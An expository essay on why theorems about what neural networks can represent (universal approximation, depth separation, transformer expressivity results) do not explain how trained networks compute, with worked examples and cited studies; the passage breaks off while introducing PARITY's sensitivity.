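# Why proofs of what neural networks can represent do not explain how trained networks work

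## Four questions about a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets using examples. Networks of this kind recognise images, translate languages and write text. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians have proved many theorems about which functions such networks can compute. The universal approximation theorems show that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. But people who ask why a trained network works usually want to know about that particular network, with the constants it has. How much the theorems help them is disputed.

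### A small network that reads digits

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics teaching site, introduces a network that recognizes handwritten digits and is small enough to describe completely. The input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The numbers pass through two hidden layers of 16 units each to an output layer of ten units, one per digit. The network predicts the digit whose output unit has the highest value.

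A unit is just a place that holds a number, its activation. To compute that number, the network takes the activations a₁, a₂, … of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

A common choice for σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It goes flat at both ends, which slows training, so many later networks instead use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

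This network's parameters are its 12,960 weights and 42 biases, 13,002 numbers in all. The symbol θ denotes the whole list, and f_θ denotes the function the network computes with it. The architecture (the number and size of the layers and the activation function) stays fixed while θ changes.

Training starts from random values of θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the ten outputs lie from the correct answers, averaged over the training images, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

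θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. There are no strokes or loops in this rule, only the loss.

For each picture, the first hidden layer produces 16 numbers. This list is the picture's hidden representation in that layer, and one can think of it as a point in 16-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction in this space responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of units.

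The hope in the lesson is that the first hidden layer detects small edges, the second detects loops and long lines, and the output layer combines those into digits. A person could build an edge detector by putting positive weights on a thin strip of pixels, negative weights on the pixels just above and below it, and zeros everywhere else. The unit would then be most active when the strip is bright and the pixels around it are dark. With enough patience, a person could try to set all 13,002 of the network's parameters this way. A construction is a set of parameters that someone chooses by hand in a proof to show that a network can represent a function.

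3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* reports that the trained network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but not in the way its designer planned. The weights into its first hidden layer look almost random, with some loose blobs and no tidy edges. Given an image of pure noise, it confidently outputs a 5. This is one teaching example with an old-fashioned design, and many other image networks do learn to detect edges. But it shows that a network can work well even when its designer's sensible plan is wrong about how it works.

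### Capacity, training, generalisation, mechanism

Four different things are in play in that story:

- Capacity: can some setting of the parameters compute the function, or come close to it?
- Training: will gradient descent, on finite data and from a usual random start, find such a setting?
- Generalisation: will the result be right on new data?
- Mechanism: by what steps does the trained network turn an input into its output?

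An architecture's representational capacity, or expressivity, is the set of functions it can compute for some setting of its parameters. A capacity theorem proves that some setting computes or approximates a given function, or that none does. Learnability is whether training finds parameters that compute the function. Training only lowers the loss on the examples, so a network can fit them without computing the function, which is why generalisation is a separate question.

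Mathematicians have a standard way to separate capacity, training and generalisation. Call R the average squared error of a network over all possible inputs, and R̂ its average squared error on the training examples. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the inequality

R(trained) ≤ [R̂(trained) − min R̂] + 2 max |R − R̂| + min R

where the minimum and maximum (strictly, infimum and supremum) run over every setting of the parameters. The final term, min R, is the approximation error: the best that any setting could do. The bracket is the optimisation error, or how far training fell short of the best possible fit to the examples. The middle term is the generalisation error, the worst gap between performance on the examples and performance everywhere.

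A theorem that a good approximation exists bounds only min R. That term can be tiny while the other two stay large. A richer architecture may even make the middle term larger, because the maximum is then taken over more functions.

Experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) show that representational capacity alone explains little about how well a network generalizes. Networks trained on a dataset's true labels did about as well on new examples as on the training examples, while networks trained on random labels did much worse on new examples. This gap is expected, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over. But an architecture has the same representational capacity whichever labels it trains on, so the architecture alone cannot account for the difference. The paper also points out that the classical capacity theorems concern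 a function over its entire domain, whereas a training set has only n points, and fitting n points is a much weaker requirement.

Capacity is still relevant to generalisation. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) derives a lower bound on accuracy on new data from how well networks can express the data distribution. The bound requires enough samples and, separately, a large enough network. The paper offers this as an explanation of why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still generalise. However, the result assumes that training has succeeded, since it applies only to networks that have at least approximately minimised the training error.

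Kutyniok's inequality has no term for mechanism, because R and R̂ depend only on the network's outputs. If the trained network were replaced by another with identical outputs but completely different internals, every number in the inequality would stay the same. Kutyniok lists explainability as a separate and still wide open field, which starts with a trained network and no knowledge of its training, and looks for the features of the input that were crucial to a decision. This is narrower than asking for all the steps between input and output. A thesis from two years later, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), names optimisation, generalisation and expressiveness, but not mechanism, as the fundamental questions from the perspective of learning theory.

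### An existence claim and a claim about one network

For a target function g, a tolerance ε and a region K of inputs, a positive capacity theorem has this form:

there exists θ such that |f_θ(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in K.

Some versions require only a small average error over the inputs that are likely to occur, so the network can still be badly wrong where data are rare. In either version, θ can take any value the proof requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes an approximation theorem as "a statement about the existence of functions, not a complete explanation of learning".

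An answer to the mechanism question is about the particular parameters that training returned, θ_trained. It has to be something like a description of which features of x the network computes first with those parameters, and how it then combines them to produce its output. The existence statement does not mention θ_trained, so it cannot by itself imply such a description.

One might still hope that a network which computes the right function must compute it in roughly the way the proof does. A toy case is enough to dash this. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and ask for the output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function that logicians call exclusive or. A "difference network" does it with two ReLU units:

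ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A "counting network" does it with two as well:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), both networks output 0, 1, 1 and 0. In the difference network, one hidden unit is active when only x₁ is on and the other when only x₂ is on. In the counting network, one hidden unit holds the number of inputs that are on, and the other is active only when both are. Either formula proves that two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive or. Someone who trained a two-unit network and found it right on all four inputs would not know from this which of the two arrangements, if either, it used. The arrangement can affect the output on other inputs. For (½, ½), the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1.

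Impossibility theorems do apply to the trained network. Suppose the hidden units have no activation function and pass on their weighted sums. The output then has the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c, however many layers there are, so the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). For exclusive or, those totals must be 0 and 2. So no θ computes exclusive or, including θ_trained, however much data or computing time is used in training.

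We can also safely infer capacity from a trained network, because if training returns parameters that compute g to within ε, then those parameters exist. But we cannot infer a trained network's mechanism from the fact that such parameters exist.

Hand-made parameters can still be useful evidence about a trained network if someone has studied the trained network first. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found families of units that respond to curves at different angles. They read a curve-detecting algorithm off the trained weights, then set new weights by hand to carry out the same algorithm, and the copy behaved much like the original. The copy alone would show only that InceptionV1 can detect curves this way, but the comparison with the trained weights makes it evidence that the trained network uses this algorithm.

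### What a layer responds to

The semantics of a layer is the correspondence between the layer's features and categories or relations in the data. In InceptionV1, for example, early layers contain edge and curve detectors, and later layers contain units that respond to wheels, floppy ears, or dogs' heads seen from many angles. Features in one layer feed features in the next, so a car detector draws on wheel and window detectors. Saying that a layer represents dogs is therefore a claim about θ_trained. It means that, with these parameters, some unit or direction is active when there is a dog in the picture and mostly inactive when there isn't.

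Some units do not fit such a description. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether meaningful features are typical, and that people often lack clear language to distinguish a unit that detects an object from one that detects a texture usually found with it.

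In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, the architecture partly imposes the order from simple to complex features, because a unit in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the picture and could hardly respond to a whole dog. Vision transformers have no such restriction, since even their first layer can draw on the entire picture. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, a method that finds the images which activate a unit most and picks the best-fitting label from 20,000 common English words. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and other natural things dominated. In one model, 19 units in the first layer had the label "green". The architecture would have allowed complex features in the first layer, but training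 produced simple ones there, which a capacity theorem for vision transformers would not predict.

There is reason to be cautious about the labels. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only about 310 to 330 of each layer's 768 units, those whose labels scored above the layer's average. An earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect found that roughly 55 to 80% of its descriptions fit. A label also describes only what a unit's activity correlates with, so it doesn't establish how the rest of the network uses that activity. Still, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) finds a similar order in ResNet50, a convolutional network, with more textures and colours in lower layers and more animals and objects in higher ones. The more extensively trained ResNet50v2 has more features for whole animals and fewer for animal parts, which the paper attributes to the extra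 training.

### From what is possible to what training produces

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) traces the earliest theoretical questions to expressivity, which concerned what simple models can represent and how they can learn it from data. Theorists then turned to statistics and asked when learning from a finite sample generalises. Multilayer networks later trained and generalised better than the classical theories could guarantee, and they developed structured hidden representations that those theories were not designed to describe. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) had already pointed out that the shallow networks of the first capacity theorems were very different from the deep ones that had proved successful. Simon and colleagues think the field has since turned from a largely mathematical study of what is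 possible to describing and predicting what trained networks do, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". They consider it apparent that deep networks are expressive enough, but unclear how training selects a good function from the enormous set available.

The capacity theorems are correct and useful. A positive result shows that an architecture can represent a given function, a quantitative one indicates how large the network has to be, and a negative one can save an engineer from a futile search. But proving that a network can represent a function does not by itself explain how a trained network computes it, or why training found it. How much the proof contributes to such an explanation depends on which parameters it constructs and whether training ends up anywhere near them.

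## What the proofs of universal approximation and of the advantage of depth construct

The best-known capacity theorems are about networks with a single hidden layer. With n hidden units, such a network computes

f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

where x is a list of d input numbers, wᵢ·x is the weighted sum that hidden unit i takes of them, bᵢ is the unit's bias and cᵢ is its weight in the output. There are several proofs that this formula can approximate almost anything. They go about it in very different ways, and one of the most famous never writes down a network at all.

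### Three theorems about one hidden layer

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989), Cybenko assumed that σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that σ(z) approaches 1 as z grows and 0 as z falls. It doesn't have to rise steadily in between. He proved that for every continuous function g on the unit cube [0,1]^d and every tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of g at every point of the cube. He put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. In classification, the correct output jumps between labels, which a continuous network cannot do, so he proved instead that some network comes within ε of the right label everywhere except on a set of inputs whose volume can be made as small as one likes. The theorem does not restrict where those inputs lie.

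Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, dropped the requirement that σ be continuous and allowed any "squashing function", which never decreases and goes from 0 to 1. This includes a hard threshold. For continuous targets, they obtained the same guarantee as Cybenko on any closed and bounded region. They also covered discontinuous targets, including practically every function anyone would write down. For any such target, any input distribution and any ε above 0, there is a network whose probability of being wrong by more than ε is below ε.

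*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) then showed that networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators if and only if their activation function σ is not a polynomial. The result requires only that σ is bounded on every finite interval and continuous apart from a negligible set of points. ReLU therefore qualifies, even though it grows without limit and so is not a squashing function.

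Polynomial activations fail because adding hidden units does not raise the degree of the output. If σ(z) = z², for example, every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and the sum of a million quadratics is still a quadratic. Biases matter too. If σ is the sine function and there are no biases, every unit satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so no sum of them gets close to cos x on [−1,1]. Adding biases removes this limitation, since sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

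These authors were mostly careful not to overstate their results. Leshno and colleagues wrote that their paper "does not concern learning". Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and that he strongly suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

### A proof without a network

Cybenko's argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some continuous function on the cube is out of reach of every network.

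1. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to each continuous function, gives 0 for every network, and does not give 0 for everything.
2. By the Riesz representation theorem, this rule amounts to integrating against a distribution μ of positive and negative mass over the cube. So ∫σ(w·x + b) dμ = 0 for every choice of w and b.
3. Multiply w and b by a larger and larger factor. The unit's output turns into a sharp step across a flat boundary, and it follows that the total mass on either side of any such boundary is 0.
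4. Sums of steps can imitate waves, so the integral of every wave against μ is 0 as well. This forces μ itself to be 0, which contradicts the first step.

The four steps prove that a network approximating x² exists, but they don't give any of its weights. The proof therefore explains nothing about how a network computes x². Constructive proofs also existed by 1989, and Cybenko cites several.

### Staircases, hinges and a near-cancellation

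The simplest constructive proof builds a staircase. A threshold unit outputs 0 until its input reaches some point t, and 1 from there on. Each unit's output weight sets the height of one step, so the sum of many units is a staircase. A fine enough staircase stays close to any continuous curve.

A network can approximate g(x) = x² on [0,1] to within 0.01 by dividing the interval into 100 equal pieces and outputting, on each piece, the value halfway between the lowest and highest values of x² there. The error is largest on the last piece, where the curve is steepest. There x² climbs from 0.9801 to 1, and half of that climb is just under 0.01. The resulting staircase takes 99 hidden units, one per jump, and an output bias for the first level. It is a lookup table that makes no use of the fact that x² is x times x.

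The number of cells in the table grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The same grid in ten dimensions has 100^10 cells, or 10^20. More generally, Zhao counts about (ρ/ε)^d cells for a function on the d-dimensional cube that changes at a rate of at most ρ.

This is the price of the construction, and a particular function may be far cheaper. Five ReLU units are enough for x²:

0.2 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.4) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.6) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.8)

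The graph of this sum is a chain of five straight pieces that touches the curve x² at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and stays within 0.01 of it. With sixteen hinges for each variable, a single hidden layer of 160 ReLU units gets within 0.01 of x₁² + … + x₁₀² on the whole ten-dimensional cube. Zhao points out, however, that exponential growth does occur for continuous functions in general. A continuous function can vary independently in every small region, so a method that must work in the worst case has to handle every region.

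The proof by Leshno and colleagues contains a third way to make x². For a smooth σ, they compare hidden units whose weights differ very slightly. The differences, suitably magnified, approximate the derivatives of σ(wx + b) with respect to w, and these derivatives include every power of x. For x² with the sigmoid, one version of the recipe is

x² ≈ [σ(1 + hx) + σ(1 − hx) − 2σ(1)] / (h²σ″(1))

where h is a small number and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. With h = 0.1, this network has just two hidden units and is accurate to about 0.001 on [0,1]. But each unit has an output weight of about −1,100. Their two contributions, each around −800, almost cancel an output bias of about 1,609, and the answer is the small amount left over. Better accuracy needs a smaller h, hence even larger weights. Once a network can imitate every power of x it can imitate every polynomial, and Weierstrass proved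 in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval.

It would be odd to find this arrangement in a trained network, though for the proof that doesn't matter.

### When a shallow network can be reasonably small

Cybenko's suspicion about astronomical numbers of units turned out to depend on the target. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of functions that avoid the grid. Write the target g as a sum of waves, and let |ĝ(ω)| be the strength of the wave with frequency ω (in radians per unit of length). Define

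C = ∫ |ω| |ĝ(ω)| dω

If C is finite, then for every n and any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius r, some network with n sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n. The exponent of n does not depend on the input dimension.

The proof uses Barron's condition to write g (apart from a constant) as an average over infinitely many hidden units. If one draws n of these units at random and averages them, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does when a pollster samples voters. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error. As Zhao explains, one can also get the same rate by building the network greedily, adding the best available unit at each stage. However, finding that unit is itself a hard optimisation problem, so this doesn't give a practical training method either.

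Zhao shows that C for the bell-shaped function exp(−π|x|²) is at most √(2πd), which is about 7.9 in ten dimensions. With this value and r = 1, Barron's bound gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.01 with about 2.5 million units. That is a lot of units for a smooth bump, but far fewer than 10^20.

The guarantee is weaker than Cybenko's in one respect, because it limits the average error rather than the error at every point. It also weakens as functions oscillate faster. If g oscillates q times faster, C becomes q times larger and the bound on the squared error becomes q² times larger. The theorem doesn't apply to continuous functions whose C is infinite.

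*Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* adds the effect of finite data. For a network with n hidden units and d inputs, trained on N examples, the total error is at most of order C²/n + (nd/N) log N. Adding units shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. With 512 hidden units, 2,352 inputs and 50,000 examples, nd/N is about 24 before the logarithm, so the bound guarantees nothing for a target whose values lie between 0 and 1. Yet engineers routinely train networks this large or larger, and many of these networks do well on new data.

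### Universality is too common to explain much

Hornik and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their theorem than the others did. They wrote that the successes of neural networks are "not just flukes" and reflect a general ability to approximate functions. They argued that any failure must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a target that the inputs do not determine.

The part about failure is reasonable, but the part about success is much less so, because many methods with very different track records are also universal. These include polynomials, sums of sines and cosines, and many kernel methods, which predict by adding up weighted measures of similarity between a new input and the training inputs. With the common Gaussian measure of similarity, such sums can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Universality therefore does not explain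 why deep networks became so good at recognising images, since high-degree polynomials are also universal and have had no such success.

Hornik and colleagues had made a similar complaint about Kolmogorov's 1957 proof that a fixed number of units can represent any continuous function exactly, if one may choose new activation functions for each target. They wrote that this theorem "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications", because real networks use standard activation functions. Their own theorem fixes the activation function but still allows any choice of weights, while real networks get their weights from training.

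In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception architecture on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using either the real labels or random ones. The network had about 1.65 million parameters and no explicit regularisation, and it fitted 100% of the training images in both cases. On new images, it scored about 86% after training on the real labels and about 10%, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. Gradient descent took only somewhat longer to fit the random labels.

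A second comparison from the same experiment seems to bear more directly on universality.

A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units also fitted the real labels perfectly and about 99% of the random ones, but after training on the real labels it scored only about 51% on new images. Both architectures belong to universal families and both can memorise the training set, so neither property explains the gap between 51% and 86%.

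Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, calculates that 80 threshold units in one hidden layer are enough to classify all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images (training and test sets together) perfectly, whatever their labels. The ten labels are written as four-digit binary numbers. For each digit, at most 30,000 images have the less common value. Each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where a flat surface can pass through 3,072 points at once, so ten surfaces are enough to cover these images. Two threshold units per surface mark out a very thin slab that contains the images on that surface and no others. Four digits, with ten slabs each and two units per slab, require 80 units. (The images must not line up in special ways, which a tiny random nudge ensures.) A new image will almost always fall outside every slab and receive the same default label, so the network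 fits its training images perfectly without learning to recognise the objects in them.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the ability to fit noise is compatible with good generalisation and is not peculiar to neural networks. A polynomial of very high degree behaves in much the same way if its training penalises the higher powers more heavily. In his view, what matters is a flexible model combined with a soft preference for simple solutions. He relies on a type of bound that has been around for decades. For a trained classifier h with N training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

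error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

where P(h) is a weight that one assigns to h before seeing the data. If shorter descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the length of h in bits.

Suppose that a network trained on 50,000 images could be compressed to 1,000 bytes. Its error on new images would then be at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed this far, because the labels could be recovered from it and they take up about 166,000 bits. For that network the square root in the bound is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound differs between the two networks, even though their architecture is the same, because it depends on the function that training returned. It does not explain why gradient descent would end up at a simple function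 when complicated ones fit equally well. Wilson himself counts representation learning among the things that make deep networks relatively distinctive.

### What extra layers can do

None of the theorems so far needs more than one hidden layer, so they give no reason to build deep networks. Depth separation results do. The standard example uses the tent map, which takes two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

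On [0,1] the graph of T rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0. Suppose the output of T is the input to a second copy of T. As x goes from 0 to ½, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1, so the graph of T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the second copy receives the same values in reverse, and the graph traces another tent. The graph therefore has four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles that number, so k copies produce 2^k pieces with only 2k units.

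A network with a single hidden layer has to produce all of these pieces by adding the outputs of its units. Each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point, so n units give at most n bends. A graph with 2^k pieces has 2^k − 1 bends, so the shallow network needs at least that many units. For k = 10, the deep network uses 20 units and the shallow one at least 1,023. For k = 20, the deep network uses 40 and the shallow one needs more than a million.

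This count concerns exact representation, but Telgarsky showed in 2015 that a shallow network of limited size cannot even come close. The University of Oxford lecture slides *Expresivity of a deep net* give a version of the result that places 2^k evenly spaced points on the interval and labels them alternately 0 and 1. The stack of tents classifies every point correctly, while a network with ℓ layers of at most 2^((k−3)/ℓ − 1) units each misclassifies at least a sixth of them. With k = 23, for example, a network with two layers of 512 units misclassifies at least a sixth of some 8.4 million points. As before, this is because adding functions adds up their pieces, while composing functions can multiply them.

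An alternating pattern of millions of labels is not something anyone wants to learn, but the same tents help with ordinary functions. Yarotsky showed that

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64

This approximation is accurate to within 1/256, and each additional tent divides the error by four. A shallow ReLU network has to double its hinges to get the same improvement. This gives another network for x², whose hidden units compute sawtooth waves of increasing frequency.

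Even in deep networks, the number of weights needed to approximate general functions grows exponentially with the number of variables. For functions of d variables with s well-behaved derivatives, Yarotsky's deep networks need about ε^(−d/s) weights to reach error ε, up to a logarithmic factor. With ten variables and one derivative, that is ε^(−10), the same rate as for the staircase.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, argue that depth helps when the target is compositional, meaning that it is built from functions of a few variables each. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two, using seven functions of two variables each. If each of the seven has s derivatives, a deep network whose connections follow the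 same tree needs on the order of 7ε^(−2/s) units to approximate the target to within ε. The general guarantee for a shallow network requires on the order of ε^(−8/s) units. With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 700 units for the deep network and 100 million for the shallow one.

The figure for shallow networks is the best possible for smooth functions of eight variables in general, but this doesn't prove that every compositional function needs that many units. The sum of ten squares above is compositional, and a shallow network handles it with 160 units. The argument also assumes that the target has the right structure and that the network's connections match it. Still, this construction is closer to an explanation than the staircase is. Each group of units computes one of the seven functions, so the proof would also describe the mechanism if training found these parameters,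 but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

### Whether trained networks use their depth this way

In *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, a survey that extends to transformers, Li and Kutyniok suggest that approximation theory can help explain why practitioners prefer deep networks to wide ones. Depth separation can help explain this only if trained networks use depth in something like the way the proofs do.

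The number of straight pieces depends heavily on the parameters. Halving the height of the tent makes each copy compute ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½). The output then never exceeds ½, and each copy returns inputs up to ½ unchanged, so the copies after the first have no effect. A stack of ten copies has the same architecture and the same 20 units as the original, but its graph has two straight pieces instead of 1,024.

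Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a ReLU network with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows in proportion to the total number of units. Arranging the units in more layers does not produce the exponential growth of the tent construction. Their measurements suggest that the number also stays far below the exponential maximum after training, so the exponential count is a poor description of the networks people train. Depth may still be useful, because a count of pieces ignores where the pieces are and what the network does on them.

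There is also reason to expect gradient descent to miss the tent construction. Suppose the target is a stack of 20 tents, whose graph has 524,288 teeth, and a ReLU network is trained on it with squared error and inputs spread evenly over [0,1]. The target y affects the gradient only through the average of y × ∂f/∂θ, where ∂f/∂θ is the rate at which the network's output changes with a parameter. Between the points where some unit switches on or off, ∂f/∂θ is a straight-line function of x. The product of any such function and y − ½ averages to zero over a whole tooth, because the tooth is symmetrical and its average height is ½. If the network's units switch at 100 points, at most 100 of the 524,288 teeth can contribute to the gradient, which is then almost identical to the gradient for a constant target of ½. With finite data, random variation in the sample would easily exceed the difference.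 So although a network of 40 units can represent this target perfectly, the gradient provides almost no information about how to reach it.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better Only When Shallow Is Good?*, studied whether gradient-based training can learn data with a fractal structure, which has both coarse and fine detail. Only deep networks can represent these data efficiently. They proved that training is likely to fail when most of the data depend on the fine detail. For some of these distributions, a deep network trains successfully only if a shallower network can approximate the target well. They conjectured that this holds more generally.

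*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent can learn a function with a deep network only if a shallow network can approximate the function at least weakly, meaning somewhat better than a trivial guess. Shallow networks cannot do this for several of the functions used to prove depth separation, so deep networks can represent these functions efficiently but cannot learn them efficiently with gradient descent.

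A shallow network that weakly approximates a target might still need an enormous number of units to approximate it closely, and a deep network could then have a practical advantage. This may well be true of compositional targets, if their coarse features provide a useful signal early in training, and theorists have built models of hierarchical data to study such cases. But on the targets for which depth separation is most dramatic, a shallow network can do no better than guess, and the same property tends to deprive gradient descent of a useful gradient.

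## What transformers can represent and what they learn

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that take a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) as input. Theorists have been proving capacity theorems about transformers since about 2019. Many of these theorems set a stricter standard than universal approximation, because one network with one set of parameters must give the right answer for inputs of every length. Direct tests of how well such theorems predict what transformers learn have had mixed results.

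### How attention works

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and usually adds a second vector, the positional encoding, that depends on the token's place in the sequence. Each layer then updates every position in two steps. The first step is attention. The layer multiplies the current vectors by weight matrices to compute a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each position i. The score sᵢⱼ is the product qᵢ·kⱼ divided by a constant, and the softmax function converts scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

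αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)]

Position i receives the average of all the values, weighted by αᵢⱼ. In the second step, a small ReLU network processes each position separately. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean from its entries and divides them by their standard deviation.

Attention can count, at least roughly. If the query and key weights are all zero, every position has the same score and gets the weight 1/n. If the values are the input bits, each position then receives the fraction of ones in the string, and comparing this with ½ shows whether ones are in the majority. Attention can also look things up. If one position's key matches the query well enough to score 12 higher than each of 1,000 other positions, that position gets over 99% of the weight.

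Theorists often simplify softmax attention to hard attention, which uses only the position with the highest score or, in the "average-hard" version, the average of the positions that tie for it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that only softmax attention is widely used. They also distinguish encoders, where every position can draw on the whole input, from the masked transformers that generate text, where a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Choices like these can change what a transformer can provably represent.

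### Four capacity results and their assumptions

Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that sufficiently large transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, for inputs of one fixed length in a bounded region. The proof builds another lookup table by dividing the inputs into a grid, using attention to give each cell its own code number, and using the ReLU networks to convert code numbers into outputs.

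The best-known upper limit on what transformers can compute is TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer of fixed depth that uses numerical precision proportional to log n bits and answers without generating intermediate steps. The proof uses the fact that attention consists of sums and divisions, which threshold circuits can carry out in a fixed number of layers. The limit holds for every setting of the parameters. If the number of bits stays constant and the network rounds the result of every operation, the limit drops to AC⁰, the same class without threshold gates, which excludes even the majority function.

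C-RASP is a small programming language that gives a lower limit on what transformers can represent. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions, up to the current one, satisfy some condition. To check whether brackets balance, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks an error wherever there are more closing brackets than opening ones. It accepts if there are no errors and the two totals are equal at the end. A compiler can turn each count into an attention head with equal weights, so every C-RASP program gives a transformer that works on inputs of every length. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved in 2025 that C-RASP programs of a given depth are equivalent to transformers of the same depth that round to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. Such transformers can compute the majority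 function, so whether a network with fixed precision can do so depends on which operations it rounds.

A transformer that writes intermediate tokens and takes them as further input, as "reasoning" models do, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló published the original proof in 2019, assuming average-hard attention, numbers of unlimited precision and as many intermediate tokens as the computation needs.

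| Result | Attention | Precision | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some transformer approximates any continuous function on sequences | Softmax | Exact real numbers | One fixed length |
| No transformer leaves TC⁰ | Softmax or average-hard | About log n bits | Every length, no intermediate tokens |
| Some transformer runs any C-RASP program | Softmax with equal weights | Fixed, except inside attention | Every length, masked |
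| Some transformer simulates any Turing machine | Average-hard | Unlimited | Every length, unlimited intermediate tokens |

An equivalence between a transformer and a program can also hide a large difference in size. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) proves that, for a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, a C-RASP program needs a size at least on the order of 2^m/m, while one softmax head can do the task with a width proportional to m. For m = 20, ignoring constants, the program's size is about 52,000 and the head's width is 20. The program is larger because C-RASP's equal-weight attention has to retrieve every possible answer and then choose between them, whereas softmax attention retrieves just the one it needs.

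### PARITY is representable but hard to learn

PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It is the standard example of a function that transformers can represent but don't learn.

One measure of PARITY's difficulty is its sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of bits in x that change f(x) when flipped one at a time. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so PARITY on N bits has sensitivity N at every string. MAJORITY, which asks whether more than half the bits are ones, is much less sensitive on average. With three bits, no single flip changes the majority of 000 or 111, and each of the other six strings has two flips that do. The average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5, compared with 3 for PARITY. With 101 bits, the average is about 8 for MAJORITY and 101 for PARITY.

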